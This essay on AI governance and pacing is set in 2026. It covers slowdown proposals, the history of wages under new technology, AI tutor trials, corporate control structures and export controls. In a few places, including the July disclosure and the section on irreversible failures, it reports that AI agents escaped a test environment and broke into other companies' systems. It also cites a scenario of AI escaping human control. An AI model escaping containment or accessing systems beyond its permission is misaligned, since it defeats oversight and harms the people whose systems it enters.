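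Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that inspections can reveal a broken promise but cannot give a state a reason to keep its promise as technology, leaders and relative power change. The US withdrawal from a treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 supports his objection. The United States left because it no longer wanted the limits, not because Russia had broken them. But that treaty had lasted 30 years, and the AI plan needs only about 14.

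Later in July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. A week afterwards, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow down, because competition put any company that slowed down alone at too great a disadvantage. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, points out that the statement did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

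Amodei went further on 12 September and said that companies must improve their models more slowly. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Their promises were modest. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* quotes Amodei as writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He and Sam Altman of OpenAI committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. It was unclear whether competition law would let the companies coordinate anything more.

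The proposal also had a national purpose. Amodei wanted tighter export controls to keep democracies as far ahead as possible, and The Brussels Times notes that a slowdown binding China would preserve America's lead. China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as fearmongering. President Trump rejected it within two days, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

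Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month. They set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents, but Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", as Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports. After they met again in November, the US Treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. By early December the two countries had not agreed to slow down.

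The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* describes two linked problems: companies cannot slow down because of other companies, and countries cannot because of other countries. Congress could solve the first problem within the United States with rules that bind every American company. The AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for such rules in August, and in November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. Like the pause Bostrom prefers, a slowdown in the United States alone would end when competitors caught up, unless Congress was willing to let Chinese developers take the lead.

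## Does the same technology turn out differently under different institutions?

A country that cannot keep a technology out for long may still be able to decide who gains from it. To measure how much such decisions matter, one would compare the results of the same technology under different institutions. Nobody can run this experiment on a whole economy, but some cases come fairly close.

### Wages in the first factories

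British workers gained little from industrial machinery for two generations, then a great deal. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, estimates that output per worker grew by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages grew by 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Friedrich Engels described the misery of the English factory towns in 1845, when it was beginning to ease.

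Allen explains both periods without mentioning votes or unions. The new machines required factories and towns to house the workers, and employers could not easily use more labor in place of capital. Capital became scarce, and the rate of profit rose from about 10% to over 20%. Workers saved almost nothing, but owners saved roughly a fifth of their profits, so higher profits increased investment. By the middle of the century there was enough capital to match the new technology, and wages began to keep pace with output. When Allen removes population growth from his model, the pause in wage growth disappears because the country no longer has to equip so many additional workers.

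This is close to a determinist account, in which low wages paid for the investment that later raised them. But the model assumes that only property owners save. That assumption partly describes the institutions of the time, because a government could have taxed profits or rents and built the houses and drains itself.

In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) give politics a much larger role. Before 1832 fewer than 10% of British men could vote, and the law kept workers from bargaining collectively. Acemoglu and Johnson also think that early machines mostly replaced workers and that new kinds of work became widespread only after about 1850.

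The dates don't settle the matter. Wages grew by 0.86% a year between 1830 and 1860, before most working men could vote, which favours Allen. They grew faster than output only after 1860, when Parliament gave many urban workers the vote (1867) and unions secure legal status (1871). But the technology had changed too, since Britain had railways by then.

In the cotton industry, spinning machines and the power loom affected the same people differently under the same laws. Spinning machines cut the time needed to spin 100 pounds of cotton from over 50,000 hours in the early eighteenth century to about 300 by 1795. Cheaper yarn increased demand for handloom weavers, and many displaced spinners took up weaving. Then the power loom began to replace the weavers, whose real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820. The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce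 the demand for labour, but he withdrew the claim in print two years later.

The power loom explains only part of the fall in handloom weavers' wages. In 1820 Britain had about 14,000 power looms and some 240,000 handloom weavers. Most of the fall probably came from the many people who had entered this easily learned trade and from the disruption of the Napoleonic Wars.

### How long was the pause?

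Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, finds a smaller gap between wage growth and output growth than Allen did. He corrects Allen's figure for growth in output per worker from 46% to 39%, and notes that Allen's own index of living costs gives wage growth of 18%, not 12%. Other historians, including Jane Humphries, Jacob Weisdorf and Gregory Clark, have found much faster wage growth, and Clark thinks workers gained more than owners did.

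| Growth from 1780 to 1840 | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---|---|
| Allen's headline figures | 46% | 12% |
| Crafts's corrections | 39% | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | – | 35% |
| Clark | – | 46.5% |

Allen replies that Clark's price index is in several respects worse than the one it replaced, and that it still shows a pause. Crafts also sees no good reason to prefer the two higher estimates. His main disagreement with Allen is over workers' share of national income. Allen thought it fell from 56% in 1800 to 44% in 1860, but Crafts thinks it rose slightly, to 60%.

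They use the same money wages but can disagree this much because they compare those wages with different prices. Suppose a mill worker's pay and the price of food both rise by 10%, while the price of cloth falls by 20%. The worker can buy no more food than before. But the employer must now sell 37.5% more cloth to pay the same worker, so the employer isn't keeping a larger share of what the worker makes. Much of the gain has gone to people who buy cloth, many of them abroad.

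If Crafts is right, workers' living standards still rose slowly, but slow productivity growth and a rapidly growing population explain more of this, and greedy mill owners less. The price of food may also have mattered more than Allen allowed, and Parliament had some control over that, since it kept out cheap foreign grain until 1846. The British case is decent evidence that decades can pass before most people benefit from a technology, but poor evidence of how much sooner they would have benefited under better laws.

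### Robots in America and Germany

Industrial robots allow a better comparison, because factories in different countries installed similar machines at about the same time. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, studied American local labour markets from 1990 to 2007. They used each area's existing industries to predict how many robots it would receive, so a town with many car plants counted as highly exposed. They used European data for the pace of adoption in each industry, to exclude causes specific to the United States.

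Adding one robot per thousand workers in an area reduced the share of people in work there by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%. The area lost about six jobs per robot. Other areas benefited from cheaper goods, so the national losses were smaller, at about 3.3 jobs per robot and a 0.42% fall in wages.

Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, applied the same method to 402 German districts from 1994 to 2014. Each robot removed about 1.7 manufacturing jobs, but other local employers, mainly firms that provide services to businesses, added about two, so the total hardly changed. These are local effects, so the comparable American figure is a loss of six jobs per robot, not 3.3. The margin of error on the German total is two to four jobs either way, depending on how it is calculated, so even the widest margin does not reach a loss of six.

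German manufacturers mostly kept their workers and moved them to other tasks, often better paid ones, but hired fewer young people. Many young people went into services instead, and more went to university, so Dauth and colleagues think the young may not have lost out overall. Older workers who had to leave their plant usually earned less afterwards.

Institutions are one plausible reason for the difference. German law makes dismissal expensive, and works councils can negotiate over new machinery. In the more unionised half of Germany's regions, robots displaced about a third as many manufacturing workers as in the other half, and plants were twice as likely to retain staff because of the robots. But the gap in displacement is well within the margin of error, and Dauth and colleagues don't claim that unions caused it, because strongly unionised regions may differ in other ways.

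Germany also had an advantage that not every government can copy. The new service jobs came mainly from the use of robots in the car industry, which exports a large part of its output. Cheaper production may have won German carmakers customers from foreign rivals, in which case some of the job losses happened in other countries instead.

### Spreading a technology through an economy

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about national power in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He thinks a country's rise depends more on how widely it uses general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computing, than on whether it invents them first. Many scholars had assumed that countries rise by inventing the most important new technologies and dominating the industries that sell them. General-purpose technologies keep improving and are useful in most of the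 economy, but their benefits take decades to appear, and people can copy an invention much faster than they can train a workforce to use it.

Ding compares three periods. He attributes Britain's lead in the first industrial revolution more to the spread of iron machinery across many trades, helped by a large supply of practical mechanics, than to its cotton mills. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemistry and made most of the world's synthetic dyes, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and the American colleges that trained ordinary mechanical engineers in large numbers. In the 1980s, Japan overtook American companies in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many people expected its economy to overtake America's. But American businesses adopted computers more widely, and American universities taught far more people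 to program them.

Ding's three cases are too few to rule out causes other than institutions. The United States had more land, coal and people than Germany, and Japan suffered a financial crash in the early 1990s. Ding does show that the countries that invent a technology often don't gain the most from it, which is hard to explain if a technology's effects follow from its existence alone. But he measures success by national productivity, which doesn't show how different groups within a country fared. Britain was the most successful country in his first period, even though its handloom weavers suffered during it.

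His theory also holds only if broad technical education has time to take effect. If the first country to build a very capable AI system could use it to disable a rival's weapons or automate its own research, such education would do little to help other countries.

### Control at the point of use

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this kind of reasoning to AI by separating three stages, in which researchers develop a method, companies build products with it, and people and organisations change how they work to use the products. They expect the last stage to take decades, as it did with electricity. The first American power stations opened in the 1880s, but factories became much more productive only in the 1920s, after owners rearranged whole buildings around electric motors.

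Most control over AI would therefore come when people put it to use. A model has no information about whether the persuasive email it writes will be used to sell shoes or steal passwords, so email filters and bank checks can stop fraud that the model's developer can't. Hospitals, courts and regulators can demand evidence before they rely on a system, and limit what it may do without approval. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen many such defences than restrict who may build powerful models, because restrictions concentrate power and fail completely once someone gets round them.

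Cruise and Waymo had broadly similar self-driving technology, and which one survived depended largely on permits and public trust. California suspended Cruise's permit in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding the company the next year. Waymo, which had a better safety record, kept expanding.

The main reply is that fast progress leaves institutions less time to shape a technology. Suppose regulators need four years to write workable rules for a new generation of AI. If a generation lasts eight years, the rules will be in place for half of it. If it lasts two years, the rules will cover only systems that people have stopped using. AI also spreads more easily than electric motors did, since customers already own the computers it runs on.

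An AI company can also use a model internally before any customer has it. Rules for hospitals or banks could not have stopped OpenAI's agents from escaping their test environment. If AI does most of the work of building its successors, the most consequential use of the technology will be inside the companies that invent it, with no slow stage of adoption between invention and use.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since stated the limits of their view more clearly. In November 2025 they published a list of shared positions in Asterisk with Kokotajlo and others who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon escapes human control. Both groups agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if someone built and deployed it soon. They also agreed that governments should watch for a secret acceleration of research inside AI companies.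 Narayanan and Kapoor still thought such systems were much further off. They have thus acknowledged that their advice depends on this forecast, and AI has progressed quickly since they made it.

### Three trials of AI tutors

Schools are one of the few places where researchers have run randomized trials of AI use. Three trials published in 2026 had very different results.

| | Students | How they used the tutor | Effect, in standard deviations |
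|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 junior secondary pupils | In half of their maths lessons, led by a teacher | +0.26 after eight weeks |
| Tennessee | Low-performing pupils in 18 middle schools | Optional help during daily maths practice | +0.06 to +0.08 over a school year |
| US university | Students of 30 instructors | Access to a tutor built into the course | −0.37 in final grades |

A gain of 0.26 standard deviations moves a pupil from the middle of the class up to about the 60th percentile, and a loss of 0.37 moves the same pupil down to about the 36th.

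Teachers in the Sierra Leone trial were asked to build the tutor into their lessons for up to 12 hours in total (Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026, *Teaching with Gemini*). The pupils came from 12 schools in Port Loko District (Ghahramani, 2026, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*).

In Tennessee, pupils had to seek help themselves from Khanmigo, a chatbot tutor that coaches without giving answers. Nearly all of them tried it at least once but used it infrequently, according to LA School Report. Chalkbeat reports that they largely ignored it, asked about other things or tried to get it to solve the problem for them. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found that the gains were similar to those from Khan Academy's ordinary exercises without AI, and suggests that human attention may be what is missing. LA School Report also describes another tutoring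 programme that pupils in two districts used for about two and five minutes a week instead of the planned hour.

*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026) found the fall in grades at the US university by comparing sections of the same course. Students may learn less from their assignments if they get help with every one. That would fit the result, but a fall in grades alone doesn't show that it happened.

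The trials cannot establish that AI tutors work when a teacher runs the lesson and fail when students are left to themselves, because nearly everything else differed too. The students ranged from children in Port Loko District to American undergraduates, and they used different products. A tutor also has more to add where teachers and textbooks are scarce. Google helped run the trial of its own product. That trial had only 48 classes, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.49, a range that includes the Tennessee result.

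Two other experiments come closer to holding the technology fixed. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal studied 83 government boarding schools in Uttar Pradesh, India. All the schools had Khan Academy, but the researchers varied how much help they got in organising its use. As the title suggests, the help led to large learning gains, although the software was for practice and was not an AI tutor.

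In the other study, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand Turkish secondary pupils practise maths with one of two versions of GPT-4 or without AI. One version answered whatever pupils asked, while the other gave hints prepared by teachers and withheld the solution. Pupils using either version did much better in practice than those without AI. In a later exam taken without AI, pupils who had used the first version scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while pupils who had used the second scored about the same as them. The same model could thus harm learning or leave it unchanged, depending on instructions that took teachers a modest amount of work to write.

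### Young workers

Evidence on AI and jobs is less clear, partly because AI use isn't randomly assigned. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found in *No Widespread Displacement* (2026) that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but with no discernible fall in the total number of workers. A Statistics Canada study, covered by Head Topics in November 2026, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs that AI hardly affects.

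The French result resembles the German response to robots, in which employers kept existing staff and hired fewer beginners. One would expect this where permanent employees are hard to dismiss. But a similar gap appeared in the United States, where dismissal is easy, so employment law can't be the whole explanation. Employers everywhere may find it simplest to save money by not replacing people who leave, and beginners often do the routine tasks that AI learned first.

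The three studies also measure different things, and all cover years when interest rates rose and companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back. As the Canadian finding suggests, a general slump in youth hiring can look like an effect of AI to anyone who examines only the jobs exposed to it. A better test would follow the same occupations in several countries and check whether the gap was smaller where governments paid for apprenticeships or made it cheaper to hire beginners. If the gap were the same size everywhere, institutions would have had little effect on it so far.

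### Technologies that allow no second try

In all these cases, people could still do something about the damage once they saw it. A school can drop a bad tutor at the end of term. British workers eventually got higher wages, though far too late for most handloom weavers. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice rests on this evidence, but we can infer very little from it about a technology whose first serious failure is irreversible.

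Suppose one set of rules allows a 2% chance of such a failure each year, and a better set halves it. Over 30 years, the chance of avoiding disaster is 55% under the first set and 74% under the second. The rules therefore matter a great deal, but 30 years without a disaster would be weak evidence of which set was in place, because that outcome is more likely than not under either. A disaster would be stronger evidence, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, no one would survive to learn from it.

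Near misses can fill some of this gap. Petrov's false alarm revealed a fault in the Soviet warning system without a war, and AI agents that escape from test environments reveal faults in how companies contain them. Such warnings help only if someone reports them and the fatal failure would resemble earlier ones. Yudkowsky expects that a fatal failure involving superintelligence would not resemble earlier failures.

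## How much companies, investors and chip suppliers decide about AI

Experts mostly expect AI developers and governments to act on such warnings. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, from discrimination to AI-assisted weapons. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

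For each risk they knew about, the experts scored seven types of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Two types had median scores of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk: developers of general-purpose AI, and governments, regulators and standards bodies, which were scored as one group. Members of the public affected by AI mostly got 2 or 3, although the experts thought this group and AI users were the most exposed to harm. Companies that supply computing power or data also got fairly low scores. The other types were developers of specialised AI and organisations that deploy AI systems, and investors were not included.

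Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of duty, ability and contribution to the harm. They acknowledge that they did not separate who could act, who should act and whose action would make the difference. Only the last is a question of influence. Two companies about to release the same unsafe model are both responsible for the harm, but neither can prevent it alone. The company that makes chips for both may have less of a duty to act, yet it could stop both. The scores are therefore better evidence of whom experts would hold responsible than of who could change the outcome.

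### Who could withhold what

A supplier has influence over AI companies when they cannot easily go elsewhere. The replacement times in this table are rough estimates.

| Input | Who controls most of it | Who could withhold it | How soon customers could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Each company, from its own customers | Days with a rival's model, three to seven months with one that anyone can download |
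| Chip design | Nvidia, then Google and Amazon | Nvidia | One to two years, because rival chips exist but are scarce |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC, with machines from ASML | Either company | Four years or more |
| Cloud capacity | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | Each company | Months if another has room, one to three years if someone must build it |
| Capital | Technology companies, funds, the stock market | Investors acting together | Weeks if one investor refuses, never if all do |
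| Leading research | Companies for most new models, universities for many ideas | Companies that keep results secret | Often within a year |

Chip manufacturing is the hardest part of the supply chain to replace. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips supply about 60% of the world's AI computing power. But the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips designed outside China, and it needs lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. TSMC announced a factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began large-scale production there only in late 2024. If TSMC stopped selling new chips, those already in data centres would keep working, but every frontier company would soon stop growing. Neither TSMC nor ASML has tried to use this power to set conditions on AI. They would lose their best customers, and chip suppliers have refused buyers mainly when governments required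 it through export controls.

The big cloud companies are often a developer's supplier, shareholder and competitor at once. Google, for instance, rents chips to Anthropic, owns part of it and sells rival models. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Wall Street Journal figures that put Anthropic's cloud contracts at about $450 billion over seven to ten years, including $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft. If Google pulled out, Anthropic would lose about a quarter of what it has ordered, which would hurt but probably not stop it. Before the filing, the research firm PitchBook (2026) warned that the offer price would reflect the risk unless Anthropic showed a credible plan for using several vendors after 2029.

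Most AI funding is private. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government spent about $3.3 billion on non-military AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. If investors acted together, they could nearly stop frontier AI development. But they compete, and a company needs them less once it has their money. By June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments.

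Companies also dominate the research that requires a lot of computing. Stanford's AI Index found that they produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% the year before, though universities still produced more of the most cited papers. Segal counts 40 notable models from the United States that year, 15 from China and three from Europe. In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI cluster performance and China 15%. Most other countries therefore depend on foreign companies, and Segal thinks those companies could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over tax or regulation. That threat is strongest against countries with no other supplier, and downloadable Chinese models have made such countries rarer.

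### Who decides inside a frontier AI company

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and in 2023 the non-profit's board still had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Most of the staff threatened to leave. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board but offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

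OpenAI's board lost because the company's employees could move to Microsoft. If the board had held out, many of them would probably have done the same work there, so legal control of OpenAI gave the board little control over what they built. The episode is a less direct test of safety oversight, because an independent review found that the directors acted over a breakdown in trust rather than a dangerous product.

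In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove all its directors. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. Halting a release would not require dismissing anybody, so it might be less likely to cause a revolt than the board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023.

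In ordinary cases, however, Altman or someone designated in his place decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, but Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, does not. The safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. Ellen Aprill, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that it is very hard to know how well such a company is governed because it has to publish so little.

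Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026, is also a public benefit corporation. The independent Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect four of the company's seven directors. The seven founders jointly hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A majority of the founders decides how to vote this share, so any four of them can outvote all the other shareholders on those matters (Wise, *Anthropic IPO Live*, 2026). Google and Amazon own shares with no general voting rights.

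The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. A spokesperson said so in 2023, in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports the same from the 2026 prospectus. But if the trustees wanted to stop a release that the founders supported, they could replace their four directors with people willing to stop it. A majority of a company's board can normally overrule or dismiss its chief executive.

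Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing Anthropic's founders and employees to overrule the trust by voting together. A similar alliance of chief executive and staff defeated OpenAI's board in 2023 by threatening to leave. Anthropic's founders also helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, another law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule that lets the board decide whether to release a dangerous model.

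This structure restrains investors much more than it does the founders. Shareholders could sell their shares if the founders gave up a profitable model for safety, but they could not vote the founders out. If the founders wanted to release a model the trustees thought dangerous, the outcome would depend largely on the employees. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that a stock-exchange exemption lets Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a founder, sit on the committee that nominates directors. No public dispute has yet tested the arrangement.

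Anthropic has also tried to bind itself with a written policy. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, implied that the company would pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, cites a critic who says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". The third version dropped the commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally, according to a list of complaints that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic could always rewrite the policy, so it was binding only while the company's leaders thought it was worth keeping.

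### How far competition binds a cautious company

In September 2026, Amodei called for slower AI development and set out three steps. Anthropic took only one of them, letting in outside evaluators, without waiting for anyone else, as he explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The steps that would slow development depended on other companies and governments. Letting evaluators in barely slows a company down, which may be why a company in a race could do it alone without falling behind.

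Anthropic's computing contracts make it harder for the company to slow down. It owes most of the money whether or not it uses the computers, so slower releases could reduce its income without reducing its costs by much. If it pays the $450 billion in equal yearly amounts, each payment will be between $45 billion and $64 billion. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, a rate of about $67 billion a year.

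*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a race to build AI affects safety. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

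Suppose the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. But if it wins, which happens one time in *n*, the risk of disaster is higher by *ε*. The teams have no reason to change their safety when the gain equals the loss:

*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*),

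or full safety if this comes to more than 1. Adding teams lowers *s* because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to cause the disaster it is risking.

The table gives the probability of disaster when *μ* is 2. At that value, differences in ability can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
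|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Information raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut safety. Adding teams can lower the risk. If *μ* is 4, *e* is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. Only weak teams cut safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than to beat one.

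Frontier AI companies are closest to the bottom row, since public tests show everyone roughly how their released models compare. In that row, the leader's safety is its lead divided by *e*, up to 1. With *e* at 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. If it were more careful, the second team would have a reason to cut its own safety and overtake it.

The model leaves out agreements between the teams. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy about capabilities could make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. Outside evaluators could help by reporting on a company's precautions, which are separate from the company's capability in the model.

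It also assumes that safety always slows a team down. Amodei disputes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 2026. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". This effect is plausible for practices that attract staff or customers at little cost, but less so for a long delay before release. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

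Karpf objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its CEO, proposed to slow it. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself and wants regulation to change what is profitable. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's proposal but expected research to continue at the same speed while companies held back new capabilities from the public. Holding them back would not reduce the dangers of systems that companies use internally.

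### If the leader stopped

If the leading company stopped developing new models, each new level of capability would arrive when the next company reached it, a delay of roughly the leader's lead. Bostrom puts current leads at a few months, and the order changes often. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic as struggling against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026 and clearly ahead again by late October. If the lead is two months, the delay would be about two months, far less than the 16-month pause in Bostrom's example. It could be even shorter if the leader's staff, customers and rented chips went to its competitors.

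If every company that keeps its models private stopped, developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, would eventually take over. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the frontier and that Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, put the general gap at 4.4 months in a September report, and Epoch AI estimated four months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the gap in cyberattack and defence skills at six to seven months.

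Open models are serious competitors. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think the best of them can do much of the coding and agent work that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. But few people can run one at home. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, lists 64 or more specialised chips for running Kimi K3. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top open model.

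A halt by all the private developers might delay AI progress by more than these gaps suggest. Suppose they stopped for a year, and open-weight developers started three months behind and kept up their usual pace. The open-weight developers would end the year three months behind where the frontier would otherwise have been. But they have learned a great deal from the private companies' methods and models, and might slow down without new ones to learn from. At half their usual pace, they would make six months of progress and end the year nine months behind. A halt in chip production would have a broader effect, because it would slow both the leaders and most of their followers.

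A company can have more influence over what its own model does than over when equally capable models arrive. When critics questioned whether Anthropic was still cautious, Amodei listed choices such as delaying its Mythos model, filtering biological questions very strictly and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were expensive. Delaying a model gives people time to prepare only if no rival releases an equally capable one in the meantime.

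Moonshot chose to remove material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the model in October 2026. If a previous model scored 30% on a hacking test, and its successor would score 90% with such material and 80% without it, removing the material would give up a sixth of the improvement. The removal matters more for an open-weight model than for a private one because users can remove a downloaded model's refusals, but they need data and expertise to teach it missing skills.

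How much this hinders attackers depends on which other models they can download. Barry found that GLM-5.3, from another Chinese developer, Z.ai, was the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks. If a rival's open-weight model scored 85% on the test in the example, an attacker could switch to it, and the removal would lower the best score available to attackers by 5 points instead of 10.

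## How much governments decide about AI

Unlike a company, a government can bind every developer in its territory, and it can fine or shut down any that refuse. But these powers change what companies do only if the government uses them or companies expect it to. In 2023 President Biden used a Korean War law on industrial production to order American companies to report their largest training runs. President Trump cancelled the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, although the law still gave him the power to require the reports.

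### Chips for China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing chips just within the limits. The H800 calculated about as fast as the banned chip it replaced but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. The government banned the H800 a year later, and Nvidia designed the much weaker H20. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked that too, causing Nvidia a $4.5 billion loss on inventory and orders. It then allowed sales again in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let China buy the considerably stronger H200, for a 25% share.

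The controls changed what Nvidia sold, but their effect on Chinese AI is harder to measure. The United States had about five times China's AI computing power in May 2025, partly because American companies spend more. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Chinese companies could also legally rent computing power in foreign data centres, and their own government discouraged them from buying some of the Nvidia chips that Washington still allowed.

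Both sides of the debate over US chip export controls cite the Chinese company DeepSeek. In December 2024 it released a model close to the best American ones and reported training it on only about 2,000 H800 chips. That suggests the controls failed. But earlier that year its founder had said that his company's problem was the chip bans, not a shortage of money.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose Chinese developers have a fifth of the American computing power, both totals grow 2.5-fold a year, and the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. What developers can do with their chips then improves 7.5-fold a year, so the Chinese lag is

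ln 5 / ln 7.5 ≈ 0.8 years,

or nearly ten months. If China would have had half the American total without the controls, the lag would have been about four months. The controls would then have added between five and six.

The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were only about three to seven months behind the frontier in late 2026. Chinese developers may have done better than the calculation predicts by learning from American models' answers or by concentrating their chips on a few projects. The comparison that matters is with what they would have achieved with unrestricted chips, and the observed gap doesn't show that.

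Amodei wants to use the lead that controls provide. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he supports three bills to tighten the controls, which lawmakers were trying to include in a defence bill due by the end of 2026. He also wants a law that makes companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successors. A company that made two such models a year would wait four to six months in total, about as much time as the controls gained in the example. It would lose less time than that, because its researchers could keep working with the older model.

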